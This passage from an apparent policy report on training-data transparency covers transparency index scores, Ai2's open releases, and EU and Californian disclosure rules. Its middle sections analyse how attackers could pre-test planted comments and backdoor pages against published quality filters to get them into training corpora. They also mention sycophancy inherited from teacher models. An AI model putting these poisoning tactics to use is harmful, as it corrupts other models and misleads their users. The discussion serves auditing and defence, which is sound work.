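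Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave developers of open-weight models higher scores overall than developers of closed ones, but IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged 81, account for that lead. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30, below the closed developers' average of about 35. Each of the three earned one of the five points on data properties, for disclosing how much data it had used. Someone who downloads Qwen or Llama can therefore learn roughly how much text the model was trained on but can't find out what that text was.

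Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of sixteen notable open releases includes the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Meanwhile, in August 2026, open-weight models were eight of the ten most used models, by amount of text processed, on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models.

### The developers that release data

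Ai2 publishes the fullest record of any developer discussed here, although it can't supply the training data for the outside models that generated much of its synthetic text. Stanford's Marin and the Swiss model Apertus are also fully open. NVIDIA has released large parts of the data for its Nemotron models, but not all of it. An auditor who finds a suspicious page in the released data can conclude that the model probably trained on it, but can't rule out training on a page that is missing, because that page could be in the part NVIDIA kept back.

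So few developers release their training data that a change of plan at one of them would matter. In March 2026, Ai2 (2026) released another language model with its weights, checkpoints and training code. In June, a dispute arose over whether the institute would keep training models from scratch. On 30 November, it released five Olmicro models, which it had pretrained itself on between 423 billion and 5.07 trillion tokens. The largest is less than a tenth the size of the largest Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion parameters. The release shows that Ai2 still trains small models from scratch, but not whether it will train another 32-billion-parameter model that way.

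### What publication makes possible

Much of the evidence in earlier sections depends on published corpora. Waight and colleagues counted state-coordinated pages in CulturaX, Ceron and colleagues counted left- and right-leaning documents in Dolma 3, and Blank, Ying and colleagues traced Olmo 3's sycophancy to its teacher models. The training data of commercial models was private, so Waight and colleagues had to infer what it contained from how the models completed phrases.

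Ai2 makes the same case by listing problems that independent researchers found using its releases. These include gaps in medical knowledge, the reuse of human-written text, and the unintended behaviours that Goodfire studied. Ai2 compiled the list itself, so successes will be overrepresented, but the Goodfire and sycophancy findings led to specific changes in the data that reduced the faults.

Publication also helps defenders understand attacks. Because Ai2 had released its filters and cut-offs, Graf and colleagues could estimate how often planted comments survive filtering. They found that the filters score a comment together with the article above it, a weakness that developers with similar pipelines can fix.

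A family of fully open models also lets researchers test a suspicion on the smaller models before they pay for a large training run. Ai2 fitted a trend to the benchmark scores of the four smaller Olmicro models and predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points. Planted behaviour may not follow as predictable a trend, since in the experiments described earlier, effects grew with model size in one case and shrank in another.

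People who find their own writing or personal details in a published corpus can ask the developer to remove them. Removal affects the next model trained on the corpus but not the weights already released. It also makes auditing harder, because the published data gradually stops matching what the model trained on. If a newspaper had its reports on the dam failure removed, a later search would overstate the sabotage story's share of the coverage in the training data. A public log listing the site and date of each removal would let auditors account for the missing text.

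### What publication gives attackers

Graf and colleagues point out that open projects reveal their exact sources and share their curation tools, so an attacker could revise text until it passes those tools. They do not measure the size of this advantage.

The study's experiment with revised comments suggests that attackers gain little from testing comments against the filters in advance, because a comment's survival depends mostly on the article above it. Someone who writes the whole page could gain much more. In the study, 5.5% of the extracted pages with planted comments passed the filters. If an attacker tested every page and posted only those that passed, nearly all would survive, up to 18 times the share in the study. The true gain would probably be smaller, since the filters mostly remove clutter and bad prose, which a competent writer would avoid without testing.

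Ai2's published curve for repeating good pages also helps attackers, because an attacker who can run the classifier knows what score to aim for.

Attackers can also search a published corpus for text they planted. Because they know its exact wording, they can find out in seconds which sites carried it into the data. But they learn this only after the developer has collected the data, so it helps them only with later attacks. An auditor looking for an unknown backdoor has to search billions of documents without knowing what text to look for. The corpus stays available, though, so auditors can search it again if someone develops a better way to find planted text.

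Keeping a pipeline secret doesn't remove these advantages entirely. An attacker can practise on DCLM's or FineWeb-Edu's public classifier and hope that a closed developer uses something similar. This would work less well than testing against the real filters, since even a different text extraction program can change which pages get into the dataset.

Whether publication helps auditors more than attackers depends on the kind of influence. State-coordinated text reached CulturaX in large quantities without anyone needing to study its filters, and counting pages is the best way to detect it, so publication helps auditors a lot and the state very little. Backdoors are a harder case, because publication helps the attacker test and search, while the auditor may not know what to look for. To measure the effect, researchers could ask two groups to write pages for the same pipeline, show only one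 group the filters, and compare how many of each group's pages pass.

### Costs unrelated to attacks

Most developers have reasons for secrecy unrelated to poisoning. A searchable corpus lets copyright holders check whether a developer copied their work, and Anthropic settled one copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, for $1.5 billion. Wan, Klyman and colleagues think that litigation discourages disclosure about data, but note that it can't explain the differences between companies. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing the resources behind its model, including its data, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none.

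Publishing a corpus also spreads any personal information in it. Someone who deletes an old forum post can't delete the copies that strangers have downloaded as part of a training set. A developer that has spent heavily on finding a good data mixture also gives it to competitors for free. These disadvantages fall on the developer and the people whose text it collected, while most of the benefit goes to outsiders, which may explain why so few companies choose to publish their training data.

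### Partial disclosure

The compromise of publishing the data but withholding the filter settings would protect the settings poorly. If the developer publishes both the pool and the final mix, anyone can compare them and estimate the cut-off. Even with only the final mix, an attacker could train a classifier to tell its pages from random web pages. Gururangan and colleagues built a working version of GPT-3's filter from little more than OpenAI's description of it.

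Another option is to let vetted auditors inspect the data in private. Companies already earn a point in the Index if any third party has direct access to their training data. IBM earned it, and at most one other company did. Private access avoids republishing copyrighted and personal text, and it would suit a search for backdoors, where publicity may help the attacker. The verification methods of Choi and colleagues, described earlier, also assume that a trusted auditor receives the data.

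The weakness of private disclosure is that someone has to choose the auditors and decide what they look for. A security firm hired to find backdoors would be unlikely to count pages in African American English or compare Chinese pages with government scripts. Partnership on AI warns in its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) that private disclosure alone can't create the trust that public transparency does. The report covers what happens after models are released, but the objection applies equally to training data.

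A developer could also let people check particular sites without publishing the corpus. The European Commission recommends a voluntary version of this, in which rights holders and others with a legitimate interest can ask whether a developer scraped and used their material from a given website. A newspaper could learn whether its articles were used, but an auditor who suspects a campaign on unknown sites would not know which websites to ask about.

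### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

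Open-source models get no exemption from this duty. The summary must cover every stage from pretraining to post-training, but at a very general level:

- **Size.** For text, the provider picks one of three ranges. The middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so Olmo 3's 5.93-trillion-token mix falls in the same range as a corpus of 2 billion.
- **Public datasets.** The provider must name each dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its kind, and can describe the rest in general terms.
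- **The provider's own crawls.** It must list the top 10% of web domains by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.
- **Licensed data.** It must say whether it has licences and for what media, but need not name the rights holders.
- **Synthetic data.** It must name the general-purpose models that generated the data, if they are on the market, and describe any others.

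The 3% threshold could leave some of the most influential data unnamed. Another developer that trained a model on Ai2's published pretraining and midtraining mixes would have to name the pretraining mix, but could describe the midtraining mix in general terms because it makes up only 1.7% of the total. Yet midtraining data can change a model much more than its share of the text suggests, and post-training sets are even smaller.

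The domain list has a similar gap because it covers only pages that the provider crawled itself or paid someone to crawl. If the pages came from Common Crawl, the provider names it but doesn't have to list any of the sites in it.

Companies were slow to comply. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a January 2026 search that found four summaries, for SmolLM3, Apertus, the Polish model Bielik and a model from Bria AI, and none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The search took place seven months before enforcement began, so it doesn't show what companies did once they could be fined.

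The researchers scored each summary on up to 242 points. Apertus did best, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. They also scored a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4, though Microsoft had not labelled it as an EU summary, and gave it 33% and 25%. Microsoft answered the question of whether public data was used to train the model by stating that it follows the relevant laws on personal information.

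A provider can get a high score by filling in the form well without revealing much about its data. Bria's summary received an A for usefulness even though the model used only licensed data, about which the template asks very little.

Training-data summaries for modified open-weight models can also leave out the original model's data. A company that modifies someone else's model enough to become its legal provider has to describe only the data it added. Bielik's makers fine-tuned a Mistral model, and Blankvoort and colleagues found no summary from Mistral. A reader of the Bielik summary could therefore learn about the Polish legal texts used for fine-tuning, but not about the much larger body of text used to train the original model.

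California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires a similar high-level description from developers who offer generative AI to Californians, whether or not they charge for it. The description must cover the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, and whether they contain copyrighted or personal material. Unlike the EU template, the law also requires developers to describe in general how they cleaned or modified the data. That could reveal that a quality filter exists, but developers don't have to release the filter or the examples used to train it.

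### What a summary would reveal

The table sets the kinds of influence described in earlier sections against what the EU template requires.

| Influence | What the summary would show |
|---|---|
| Comments or backdoor documents planted on pages in Common Crawl | That the developer used Common Crawl |
| State-coordinated text on ordinary websites | The languages in the data, but no sign of who wrote the text |
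| A propaganda network's own sites | Their addresses, if the developer crawled them itself and they rank high enough |
| Quality filters and topic mixing | Steps taken to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content, but no quality filter or exact mixture |
| Answers written by other models | The names of those models, if they are on the market |
| Pages that a chatbot fetches during a conversation | Nothing, unless the model also learns from them |

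The AI Office would not find planted text by checking the summaries either. The European Commission says the office will not check whether a provider used specific content, and it relies on providers to report accurately and in good faith.

Auditors could still use the summaries to answer some narrower questions. Each summary must give the month when the provider last collected training data. If that date is right and the model has had no further training, a chatbot that repeats a story invented after that month must have got it from a web search or from the conversation itself. An auditor could have used the date to distinguish retrieval from training in several of the Pravda cases.

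The entry on synthetic data would probably be the most useful. For Olmo 3 Instruct, it should list the Qwen models that wrote many of the paired answers in preference training. Someone who noticed the assistant's sycophancy could then test those models for the same fault. But the summary wouldn't show which models wrote the preferred answers and which wrote the rejected ones, and the sycophancy came from the difference between the preferred and rejected answers.
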